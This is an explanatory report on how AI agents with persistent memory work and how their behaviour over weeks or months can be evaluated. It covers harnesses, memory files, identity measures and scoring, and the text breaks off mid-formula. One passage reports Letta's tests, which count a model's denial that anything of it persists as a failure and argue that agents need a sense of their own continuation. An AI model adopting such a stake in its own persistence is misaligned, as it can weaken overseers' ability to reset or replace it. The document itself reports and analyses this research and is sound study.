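# Persistent memory and accumulated work in deployed AI agents: how behaviour over long periods is measured

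## How an AI agent keeps going between sessions

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works in a loop with tools to take actions as well as give answers. For example, a coding agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, and an assistant agent reads mail and books appointments. Most agents so far have worked on one task and then stopped. Some now work for the same person or company for weeks or months, and carry memory files, unfinished jobs and earlier results from one day into the next. Measuring the behaviour of such an agent is harder than scoring a single task, because what it does in week ten may depend on what happened in week two. What the software around the model stores and discards determines how strong that dependence is and how it arises.

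That software, called the harness, gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. An Anthropic speaker at the AI Engineer World's Fair (2026) described its basic job as a loop: call the model, run any tools specified in its output, return the results, manage the accumulated text, and repeat. All of that text must fit into the context window, which is the text a model can read at one time. A session is one stretch of work within a single context window, and its record is called a transcript.

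A model keeps nothing from a session after it ends. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on the text in its context window. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed after release, so anything the model appeared to learn during a session was only text in that session's window. The harness starts the next session with the same weights and an empty window. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

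A bigger context window only postpones the problem. Osmani points out that even a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up, and that performance gets worse well before the limit, an effect developers call context rot. An agent that has to work for months therefore needs persistent memory, which is information stored outside the model that later sessions can read.

### One cycle of an always-on agent

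Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) explains how such an agent works. Anthropic acknowledges that the name is a little misleading, because "always on" describes what the user experiences and the agent is inactive most of the time.

A cycle begins with an event, such as a message from the user, a scheduled time or a signal from another program. The harness starts a session, and the agent repeats its usual loop of model calls and tool calls until it has completed the task. It then saves information about the session to a store outside the model and stops. Anthropic calls one such stretch of work a run. Between runs, the agent makes no model calls and uses no tokens. Only the stored records and a rule for when to start the model again remain.

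The guide lists an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox as the five components a harness needs to keep an agent going between sessions. The inbox is a durable list, usually a database table, to which every source of events writes and from which a background worker takes events. If the sources called the agent directly, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The list also tracks each event's status, which helps anyone trying to reconstruct later why the agent woke up on a given day. Timers wake the agent at set times, memory holds what carries over, permissions limit what the agent may do, and the outbox delivers its work to the user.

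*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a simple home-made set-up in which a small computer starts a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, five times a day. The agent works across eight code repositories, where it sorts reported issues, repairs failing automatic tests, updates outside software packages and builds features that Holloran requested the night before. It submits its changes as proposals, which Holloran reviews and merges, and the next run starts from whatever has changed. In a set-up like this, much of what carries over between sessions is in the repositories, as merged code and open requests, so the agent would find it even without a memory file.

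### Forms of memory

The fullest record an agent can keep is the transcript, which contains every message and tool result in order. It soon outgrows the context window, but the harness can store it elsewhere. Anthropic's hosting service, Managed Agents, stores the whole session log outside the window and lets the model fetch parts of it by position, such as the few events before a particular moment. No events are lost, but the model still has to retrieve the right ones.

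More often, the harness shortens the transcript through compaction, which replaces the original messages in the context window with a summary so that work can continue. Anthropic's engineers note that those messages are recoverable only if something has stored them. Because the summary is written before anyone knows which details the later work will need, some loss of information is hard to avoid.

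With notes, unlike summaries, the agent or its user decides during the work what is worth writing down. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, a white paper about the company's coding agent Codex, describes memory as a notebook kept outside the conversation. One layout it suggests is a folder with a to-do file and subfolders for people, projects and general notes. Notes can also guide an agent through a single large job. The example in OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* uses a plan file of small milestones, each with its own checks, and a rule that the agent must fix any failure before moving on. The file also records decisions so that the agent does not go back and forth between two designs. Because the notes are ordinary text files, a person can read and correct them before the agent next uses them.

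Written notes still have to get back into the model's context window. Cloudflare, which hosts agents for developers, documents two ways to do this. Short notes go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives at every turn. Cloudflare's example includes a block of facts about the user, limited to 1,100 tokens, and a task list, limited to 2,000. Larger collections go into a searchable store, which takes up no room in the window until the agent queries it. Notes in the prompt use up space at every turn, whether or not they are relevant. A searchable store doesn't help if the agent never searches it or searches for the wrong thing.

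Some agents also have an identity file. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent that people run on their own machines, keeps a file named SOUL.md that describes the agent's character, tone and limits. The harness loads this file at the start of a session, and the agent can edit it. If an OpenClaw agent sounds different after several months, the cause may be its own earlier edits to the file, even if the model has not changed.

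An agent carries over more between sessions than memory in the everyday sense. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, prefers the term "persistent state", which includes task lists, permissions, login credentials and the conditions that trigger an action. A half-completed purchase and a calendar reminder both count as state. In Codex, for example, the command that resumes an earlier job now restores the saved permissions and working folder, according to oaoage's *Codex CLI 0.172.0* (2026), a Japanese summary of the November release. Such state affects what the agent can do next, even though the model doesn't recall it as a fact.

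### Three levels of learning after deployment

An agent that stores information and reads it later is learning in some sense, even if its weights are fixed. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort the learning mechanisms into three levels according to where the adaptation occurs.

At the first level, the system accumulates information in its context window over the turns of a session, responds differently because of it, and loses it when the session ends. The second level adds an external store that the system can write to and read in later sessions. Examples are chatbots with memory features and agents that edit their own files. At the third level, the system's own parameters change in response to what happens after release. These may be the model's weights or the architecture of the agent around it. Changing weights in this way is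 still mainly a research topic. The levels can occur together, and the second and third can work separately for each user or centrally for everyone. A system with none of the three is called frozen.

In their notation, $z_{s,t}$ is the internal state of the system after turn $t$ of session $s$, and the system draws its output for an input $x$ from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system the state stays at its starting value, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$, so the distribution depends only on $x$, and a test on the day of release remains informative later, for every user. If the state can change, the output distribution for the same question may differ between March and June. Two copies of the same model used by different people will also come to behave differently.

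The second level matters most for an agent that works for months, because the first is lost when each session ends and the third is rare. Operators sometimes replace a running agent's model with a newer version but keep its memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues reasonably exclude new releases from continual learning, because the system did not adapt by itself. But anyone who compares an agent's behaviour in January and June needs to know whether the same model was reading the files in both months.

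### What "long-running" means

People use "long-running" for at least three things, and evidence about one of them is often poor evidence about the others.

"Long-running" can describe a task that would take a person a long time, though an agent may do a week of human work in an afternoon, within one session. It can also describe a process that runs for days, as when an agent works through a large programming job without stopping. The engineering concerns are then full context windows and crashes. Finally, it can describe an agent that continues to exist, with its records, between jobs. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* uses this third sense, describing agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes." On Cloudflare's system, an agent's stored data and schedules survive a restart, but variables in working memory and open connections do not.

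One of the three can easily be present without the others. A program that checks a website every minute for a year, and resets after each check, runs for a long time but has no history. Holloran's agent is idle for most of the day but has accumulated five months of work.

Ding and colleagues build their definition on the third sense. They call an agent always-on if its policy depends on state left over from earlier as well as on the current prompt or task. (A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses what to do, which here is mostly implicit in the model and its inputs.) Running continuously is neither necessary nor sufficient. An agent that wakes once a day qualifies if stored state affects what it does, but one that runs without pause and wipes its state between requests does not.

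Ding and colleagues set three conditions that one can check against a real system. The agent must keep its identity across sessions or restarts, so that the same instance can be recovered after an interruption. It must own durable state that it can change. It must also be able to use that state in later action, since a log that nothing ever reads has no effect on behaviour. Where the state has serious consequences, Ding and colleagues add an obligation that the system should be able to record what information it had, when it had it and why it acted, so that someone can find and repair the damage if a stored item turns out to be wrong. A system can satisfy the three conditions without meeting this obligation, and they find that current systems often fail to meet it.

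The conditions exclude some systems that look similar. A huge context window alone does not qualify a model, because someone else supplies the text, which disappears after the call. A system that looks things up in a fixed library but never writes to it also does not qualify.

The definition is broader than the product name suggests. It includes an ordinary chatbot that saves memories about its user, even if it only acts when the user sends a message. Anthropic's usage is narrower because its always-on agents must also be proactive, taking actions without direct supervision. The broad definition seems better for studying how accumulated state changes behaviour, because a chatbot's memory can go stale or mislead it in much the same way as a proactive agent's. But a chatbot that waits for a message never has to decide whether to act, so results from such systems can't show how well an agent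 makes that decision.

### How common such agents are in late 2026

Agents that both remember and act unprompted became mass-market products in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI announced "dots" on 29 September. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot works in a browser on its own cloud computer and connects to over 4,000 apps through plugins. The first users were on the Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise plans. By 2 December, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI had extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, compared dots at launch with OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Meta's Muse. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), an aggregator's summary of an October essay, adds products from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but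 its count of nine is loose because it includes coding tools as well as general assistants.

Anthropic attributes the growth to falling prices and to better judgement in recent models, such as about when to check in with the user. Its Opus 5.5 model is about 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5 in ordinary use, but on one benchmark of long coding tasks the saving for each task solved was 78%. Anthropic sells these models and is giving reasons to buy them, but the price difference would matter a lot to anyone who runs an agent several times a day.

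Persistent agents are now widely available, but few have been running for long. On 5 December 2026, a dot created on launch day was less than ten weeks old. Evidence about behaviour over many months therefore has to come from other sources, such as home-made set-ups like Holloran's, research projects and simulations.

OpenAI has also tested a "persistent mode" for Codex, which the magazine Wired found in the agent's public code base in August 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) summarises the finding, and *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a longer account. Codex's existing modes stop after minutes or hours even when the task is unfinished, but in persistent mode it would keep working until someone put it to sleep. Its instructions tell it to continue after answering the user by creating follow-up tasks, pursuing them across sessions,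 and choosing among them using past interactions and what it has stored about the user. It can also message the user unprompted, but is instructed to do so sparingly. The instructions say that the mode does not widen the agent's permissions, and that the agent needs the user's approval before changing anything outside the user's own systems.

OpenAI confirmed the test to Wired but said it had no immediate plans to launch the feature, and it appears not to have launched it since. 凤凰网's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026), a summary of the company's October updates for developers, lists several changes to Codex but no persistent mode. oaoage's summary of the 24 November version doesn't list one either. Both summaries are second-hand, so they are only weak evidence that the feature hasn't launched. Dots closely resemble the persistent mode, since they also work in the background and look for things to do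 before the user asks, but this does not show that the two are the same project.

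## What makes a long run of outputs one coherent course of work

An agent can read its memory files at the start of every session and still produce thirty unrelated pieces of work. Stored state allows events in March to affect events in June, but the two months' work may be otherwise unrelated. Pacchiardi and colleagues give a good formal account of how state changes behaviour. But there is no accepted definition of what makes the resulting work coherent, so we have to assemble one from philosophy, software architecture and a few benchmarks.

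### State, profile and trajectory

In their notation, the state $z_{s,t}$ after turn $t$ of session $s$ may include earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and settings. At each turn the system receives an input $x_{s,t}$, produces an output $y_{s,t}$ and gets feedback $r_{s,t}$ from its environment, such as a failed test or a complaint from the user. An update rule, here called $U$, then turns the old state into a new one:

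$$z_{s,t} = U(z_{s,t-1},\, x_{s,t},\, y_{s,t},\, r_{s,t})$$

For an agent with memory files, $U$ includes whatever decides what the agent writes down and discards. The new state and the next input determine the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$ of the next output.

The state itself is a poor target for evaluation because it has a huge number of dimensions, most of them correspond to nothing recognisable in behaviour, and the states of two different systems aren't comparable. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, and describe them by fairly stable traits instead of by their genes and entire past. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly summarise the state in a behavioural profile, $b_{s,t}$, which consists of capabilities (what the system can do, such as plan many steps ahead) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse certain requests). The trajectory is the path that $b_{s,t}$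 takes over turns and sessions.

An agent's outputs influence its later inputs, since users react to them and the agent may choose what to look at next. This feedback is one reason trajectories may be hard to forecast.

In a frozen system the state never leaves $z_{0,0}$, so the profile never leaves $b_0$ and the path is a single point. The system still produces outputs week after week, and they differ because the inputs differ. But for a fixed list of inputs, the probability of the whole run is a product of separate terms:

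$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid z_{0,0},\, x_i)$$

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't write out this product, but it follows from their definition. If the system gets the same inputs in a different order, each input still has the same distribution of outputs, and nothing the system does in week 20 depends on what happened in week 3.

Whether an agent's state changes over time depends on what counts as part of the agent. Holloran's coding agent finds last night's merged code in the repository. If the repository counts as part of the environment, the agent could be frozen and results would still accumulate, because its earlier outputs have changed its later inputs. If the repository counts as the agent's own store, the same agent has a changing state. For judging a course of work, it seems best to count any record that the agent writes and later reads, wherever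 it is stored.

A more serious limit is that the profile leaves out particular facts. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate the profile from factual knowledge, such as a customer's billing record, and from affordances, the tools and permissions available to the system. They do this with good reason, because such details matter in specific situations and don't add up to a general trait. But a course of work consists largely of these details, including what the agent promised, which figures it published and which drafts it abandoned. An agent could lose its whole project file and keep exactly the same profile. A steady trajectory in their sense therefore doesn't guarantee coherent work, and an agent may work very coherently even while its profile changes a lot.

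### Thirty issues of a newsletter

Suppose a residents' group asks an agent to edit a weekly newsletter about local buses for 30 weeks. By the end, members want to know whether a new timetable has worked. The agent has a style guide, an archive of past issues, a list of promises to readers and a spreadsheet of delays. Here are three archives it might leave behind.

In the static archive, each of the thirty weekly issues lists that week's worst delays in the same friendly tone and layout. The issues don't contradict each other, but none uses an earlier issue's figures, so after 30 weeks nobody knows whether the timetable worked. Without the dates, a reader couldn't tell what order the issues came in.

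The revised archive ranks routes by average delay until week 12, when a reader points out that the average leaves out cancelled buses, so cancelling a route's late buses improves its rank. The agent confirms this and switches to the share of scheduled buses that arrived within five minutes of the timetable. It recalculates the first eleven weeks and prints a note about the change. The worst route in issue 12 therefore differs from the one in issue 11. By issue 30 the newsletter has comparable figures for the whole period and an answer to its question.

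The drifting archive starts the same way, but the agent models each issue on the previous one. In week 9 a paragraph on a driver's retirement runs a little long. Week 10 has a longer profile of another driver, by week 20 the newsletter is mostly profiles, and by week 30 it recommends cafés near bus stops. The agent had no instruction or new evidence to justify this change, and each issue looks much like the one before it.

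### Five conditions

None of the works discussed here offers a single test that would sort these archives correctly. Five conditions together can, though the case for some of them rests mostly on inference.

Later work has to depend on earlier work. This condition is the closest to the formal picture, and some researchers now build tasks around it. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of sessions in which, for example, a shopping agent must track earlier purchases, compatibility and the remaining budget. Resemblance is not enough to show dependence, since thirty issues may look alike only because they share a style guide. The test is to change the earlier record and see whether the later output changes. But the drifting archive passes this test easily, because the agent copied each issue from the last.

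Later work should also not contradict established facts or commitments. Asking the agent what it remembers can be a misleading way to check this, as Zhao and Zhao (2026) found in *Identity Is More Than Recall*. They gave three models sixteen invented identities each, for 48 combinations. Each identity included a "direct parent", the earlier identity it descended from. The agent named the parent in all 48 cases when asked directly, but in only one when asked for a four-sentence self-portrait. In a follow-up on eight identities, naming the wanted fields in the request raised the number of portraits with all three identifiers from none to seven. So leaving out a fact is weak evidence that the agent has forgotten it, and recalling it when asked is weak evidence that the agent will use it unprompted. Zhao and Zhao therefore distinguish between recalling an identity, composing an account of it,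 and acting on it. For example, the newsletter agent might be able to list every promise it made to readers without keeping any of them. The condition also needs an exception for open corrections, or the revised archive would fail it for correcting a mistake.

A coherent course of work can change direction, but the changes should have a reason. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose testing whether an agent keeps its commitments when no current instruction requires it and keeping them has drawbacks, and whether it revises them in response to reasons. They want to know whether an AI system could have interests of its own, but the test applies equally well to an agent's work on a newsletter. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, instead judge changes by whether they are authorised. In their design, changes to an agent's identity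 or code must go through a permitted and recorded process, and a silent reset of memory breaks continuity.

A change can have a user's approval without a good reason, or the reverse. Authorisation is much easier to check, because software can look it up in a log, whereas someone has to judge whether the reader's letter in week 12 justified a new measure. Language models are also good at producing plausible reasons after the fact, so the reason should come from something dated before the change, such as that letter.

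The sources offer less on the condition that results accumulate. The closest is *Continual Learning in Token Space* (December 2025), from Letta, a company that makes software for agents with memory. It defines the aim of continual learning as the lowest total loss, or error, over a sequence of tasks that may last for years, with the agent at each step shaped by the tasks before. But that total also falls if the agent gets better at writing newsletters that never build on one another. Accumulation here has a stronger meaning, which is that a later piece uses earlier results to do something a new agent with the same model and tools could not have done in the same time. Issue 30 of the revised archive qualifies because it draws on 30 weeks of comparable figures.

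Finally, the outputs should together serve a purpose that lasts longer than one task. Yoshizawa and Kanai include commitments for the future in their account of a self, but none of the benchmarks discussed here measures whether months of output served a purpose. The purpose can belong to the user, so the model doesn't need goals of its own. The main danger is choosing the purpose in hindsight, because some description will fit any thirty items. "Life around the buses" would cover even the drifting archive. The purpose therefore has to be recorded at the start and has to exclude something, as "Find out whether the timetable worked" excludes the cafés.

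An agent can be useful without meeting all five conditions. One that sorts mail for a year, for example, may have nothing to accumulate. Coherent work can also be poor. If the agent had recorded the delays wrongly in week 1, it could have met every condition while building carefully on bad data.

### Consistency at one time and stability over time

The difference between the revised archive and the drifting one is an old topic in the philosophy of action. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions are mostly parts of larger plans. Plans are partial, so someone who decides in March to visit Rome in August can wait until June to choose a hotel. Plans also have layers, with intentions about means inside intentions about ends.

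Bratman's norms for plans fall into two groups. At any one time, a person's plans should be consistent with each other and with their beliefs, and should include the necessary steps by the time those steps are due. Over time, plans should be reasonably stable. A planner needs some reason to reopen a settled question, because deliberation takes effort and because later decisions and other people come to rely on the answer. But plans can also be too stable, because a person who never reconsiders will carry on after the facts have changed.

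An agent can meet the norms that apply at each moment and still be unstable over time. Bratman's later essays, collected in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), discuss "brute shuffling", in which a person keeps switching between two acceptable options, neither clearly better, while staying consistent at every moment. A newsletter agent would do this if it ranked routes by average delay one week, by punctuality the next, and then by average delay again. Both measures are defensible and each issue could be faultless, but readers could not track any route over a month. A test on any single day would miss the switching. A record of decisions, like the one in OpenAI's plan file for Codex, is a practical remedy.

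Bratman was writing about people, but his reasons for stability don't depend on every detail of human psychology. AI agents also have limited resources for deliberation, and their users also rely on earlier decisions. Applying the account doesn't require claiming that a model has intentions, since the plan can be text in a file. The account also helps explain why drift is hard to catch. A change of plan usually happens at an identifiable point, where one can ask for the reason, but in the drifting archive there is no issue at which the agent decided to stop covering the timetable.

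### The measures in *Agent Identity Evals*

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, turn a similar distinction into scores. Their five measures assess how far an agent remains the same agent, a narrower question than whether its work is coherent. The results below come from their first set of experiments, which used agents built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Each of the five experiments focused on one measure but reported all five, and every reported score was 0 or 1.

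| Measure | How it is calculated | Experiments scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Start the agent many times from one prompt and ask who it is; take the largest share of answers close to a single expected answer | 0 of 5 |
| Continuity | Share of questions about earlier parts of the same session that the agent answers correctly | 3 of 5 |
| Consistency | Ask the same question in several wordings; take the share of pairs of answers that agree | 4 of 5 |
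| Persistence | Compare the agent's descriptions of itself and its goals in successive sessions | 3 of 5 |
| Recovery | Disturb the agent, then correct it; take the share of the disturbance that the corrections remove | 1 of 5 |

The agent never stated its assigned name and role closely enough to count as identifiable. Consistency failed only in the experiment designed to test it, which used reworded factual questions. These figures demonstrate the method more than they show anything about agents, and Perrier and Bennett are not entirely clear about them. Their discussion gives the fourth experiment as an example of perfect recovery, but their table lists its recovery as 0. A stable self-description evidently doesn't guarantee good use of memory, since agents in separate planning tests had perfect persistence with and without a searchable memory but planned worse with it.

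Continuity covers a single session and consistency compares different wordings, so persistence is the measure that matters most for a long run. It uses the distances between the self-descriptions that the agent gives in different sessions. If $\bar{\delta}$ is the average distance between neighbouring sessions, $\Delta$ the largest distance between any two sessions in the run and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the formula simplifies to

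$$\mathcal{P} = 1 - \frac{\bar{\delta}}{\Delta + \epsilon}$$

Dividing by the largest distance in the run can give a high score to gradual drift and a low score to harmless variation. Suppose the newsletter's description moves by the same small step in the same direction every week for 30 weeks. The largest distance is 29 steps, so each weekly change is 1/29 of it, and the score is about 0.97, which is nearly perfect. An agent that alternates between two almost identical descriptions would score about 0, a total failure, because every weekly change equals the largest distance.

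Comparing every session with a fixed starting point avoids this problem. Perrier and Bennett do this in separate plots, one of which has a sharp jump away from the initial description at about the eleventh turn. But under this comparison, the revised archive would also score worse for its improvement in week 12, because distance alone can't separate a justified change from drift. Perrier and Bennett note that their tests cover short timescales and that behaviour over weeks or months needs separate studies.

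### What persists: the model, the files or the whole system

All these measures assume that the same agent is present throughout. *The Artificial Self* (2026) lists six ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity: the weights, the persona, a single conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, a series of related models, and all the running copies of one model. Whether an agent survives a change of model or the loss of its files depends on which boundary is used.

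Letta holds that the agent outlasts the model. It describes an agent as weights plus context and expects the context to pass through many generations of models. Letta tested this principle using 17 statements from its Context Constitution, an April 2026 document that treats context as the basis of an agent's identity and memory. Another model played a user who pressed the agent for up to 20 turns to disown its past or its future. Nearly every model failed on persistent existence. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest overall, still wrote, "When this conversation ends, nothing of me ... persists."

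Letta counts such sentences as failures and argues that an agent which denies its future can't reliably keep commitments or learn. Apart from a few conversations in which agents agreed to ignore their records, the tests measured what agents said about themselves under pressure. It is not known whether those agents also do worse work over several months. Letta sells a product built on the idea that memory is what matters.

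Zhao and Zhao make the same position more exact in their architecture. They define the persistent part of an agent as $\mathcal{P}_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t)$, where $I$ is the identity record, $M$ is private memory including unfinished work, and $B$ is the agent's own versioned code, prompts and tools. The model, the harness and the host computer are replaceable. Changing only the model must leave the identity and code versions unchanged, and may add to the memory but not reset it. They moved one working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude with its memory and task records intact, but say this does not establish that the agent behaved the same way afterwards.

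Beckmann and Butlin (2026) make the best case for the other side in *Where is the Mind?*, where they ask which part of a language model system, if any, one should identify as a mind. They favour the "virtual instance", one model as it runs on one conversation. As a model processes text, its attention layers store information about each token and use it when processing later ones. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to this stored information. These links are much richer than the transcript, and another model that takes over the conversation doesn't inherit them. On this view, changing the model brings in a new individual, even in the middle of a conversation. It also seems to follow that an agent that starts a fresh session every week is a new individual every week, connected to the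 earlier ones only by text. Opus 4.7's sentence would then be roughly true.

Other philosophers give different answers. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers ties the user's conversational partner to a thread of conversational memory, which can survive a change of model. Beckmann and Butlin report that Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates and regards the persisting conversational partner as an illusion.

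These arguments concern minds, but a course of work doesn't need a single mind. A magazine can keep the same editorial line for decades while its entire staff changes. Thirty separate individuals in Beckmann and Butlin's sense could produce the revised archive if each left good enough notes. But their account does make clear that, in practice, anything the agent doesn't write down is lost when the session ends.

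Experiments that swap one part of an agent at a time give better evidence of which parts shape its behaviour. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran a simulated social network of fifty agents, each with a fixed persona prompt and a memory it wrote itself. They then swapped either the persona or the memory between an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and each of twenty others, and gave the resulting agents a battery of personality tests. Either swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor, with memory having a slightly larger effect. They also swapped both memory and conversation history between two agents and restarted the simulation, and each agent behaved like the other from its next turn. These results are good evidence that memory can change behaviour as much as a persona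 prompt does, though all twenty pairs shared the same donor, simulated world and model.

The model matters as well because, as Yoshizawa and Kanai point out, a new model may use an agent's stored contents differently even though most of them stay in place. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) measured this with two small models and 48 invented histories. When one model answered questions from free-form notes that the other had written, accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points in one direction of the swap and fell by 13.28 in the other. Accuracy hardly changed when facts were stored in a fixed format. Much of the difference between the two directions may come from how the models wrote their notes, because in an early check one model's notes kept 85.6% of the required evidence and the other's only 64.5%.

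Choi and colleagues found that a model can also pick up habits from the files it inherits. When the larger of two Qwen models took over a shopping task from the smaller one, it less often mentioned the budget or checked its work than it did with its own history, and did so almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model did both more often after inheriting the larger one's history. Summarising the history before the handover weakened these effects, which helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one. Averaged over three kinds of task, the smaller model completed 28.6% of the remaining subtasks with the full history and 14.7% with summaries.

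On this evidence, the whole system is a better unit for measurement than the model or the memory files alone, provided there is a dated record of every change to its parts. Letta is right that a course of work can survive a new model, but the new model may read the same notes better or worse and may continue the old one's habits. Suppose the newsletter's tone changes in week 15 because the operator installed a new model in week 14. The change counts as drift in the whole system because no instruction to the agent or new evidence about buses called for it. Someone with only the memory files, which are the same as before, would look for the cause in the wrong place.

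## Why a long run cannot be scored like a list of tasks

Evaluators usually give an AI system many separate tasks, start each one from scratch and average the scores. This works for a system that doesn't change between tasks. But when an agent has persistent memory, earlier sessions affect later ones, so an average can leave out most of what its user wants to know.

In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) measure whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords its instructions or makes harmless changes to its environment, such as renaming variables in a program. They score the similarity of every pair of outputs for each task, average the scores within each task, and then average across tasks. Their theorems make the usual assumptions that the runs are independent and that every task has the same expected consistency. Under those assumptions,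 the error in the final average shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. They also compare sequences of actions, which they call trajectories, but each trajectory covers only a single task.

### Long tasks are still single tasks

The best-known measure of long work comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, posts its results. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to attempt it. It then makes six independent runs of the agent on each task and fits a curve that relates the probability of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$:

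$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which the agent's probability of success $p$ falls to one half. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

METR says explicitly that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. It also requires the parts of a long task to be connected. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas in debugging a complex system each repair may reveal problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Later work therefore depends on earlier work within a run, but nothing carries over to the next run. The human times come from people with little background in the project, much like new employees. An agent that has learned a company's code over three months might do much better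 there than its time horizon suggests, and one with errors in its memory files might do much worse.

Even a task that takes a person a week is one task with one score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

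Figures for such long tasks are also imprecise. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimated growth rate is more robust. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

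Extending the curve until it reaches three months is not a reliable way to predict when agents will work well for three months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Human time may not track difficulty any better among tasks longer than those in the suite. Even a perfect forecast for three-month tasks would describe an agent that starts each of them with an empty memory.

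OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, is closer to ordinary use because it covers research inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are shares of assignments, so they don't show whether completing one assignment made later work easier or left problems for someone to fix.

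The rise since March also doesn't show how any one agent changed over time. OpenAI released new models in those months, and according to its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. The report defines an automated "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. In it, OpenAI also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of agent use and output, because research has many other bottlenecks.

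### What dependence does to the numbers

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 50 independent steps without an error about 60% of the time, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$. People often use this calculation to argue that long runs are fragile, but it doesn't show what happens in the other 40% of runs, which matters more for an agent with memory.

Suppose an agent has one session a day for 50 days and each day has a 1% chance of writing a wrong figure in its notes. The error spoils one day's work if the notes are never read again, but it spoils all the remaining days if every later session uses the figure. In a third case, the agent also rereads its notes, but each day it has a 50% chance of noticing and correcting an error left by the day before.

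| What happens to an error | Chance of 50 clean sessions | Average number of flawed sessions |
|---|---|---|
| It affects one session only | 60.5% | 0.5 |
| Every later session repeats it | 60.5% | 10.9 |
| Each later session has an even chance of correcting it | 60.5% | 1.0 |

The whole difference between one flawed session and eleven comes from the agents' chance of correcting a stored error. Tests that start from scratch can't estimate that chance, because a new agent has no stored errors to correct. They can estimate the 1%, but it is the same for all three agents.

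The order of failures also matters, and an average score doesn't show it. If two agents each succeed in 45 of 50 sessions, both score 90%, even if one makes its five errors at random times and the other fails in each of the last five sessions. A user could reasonably expect the first agent to have about a 90% chance of success tomorrow, but would want to stop the second and find out what had changed. If five errors fell at random among 50 sessions, the chance that they would all fall in the last five is 1 in 2,118,760, so something has almost certainly changed in the second case.

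Dependence also reduces how much an evaluator can learn from a long record. Suppose the results of neighbouring sessions have a correlation of $\rho$, those two sessions apart $\rho^2$, and so on, while the underlying success rate stays constant. In a long run of $n$ sessions with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is then approximately

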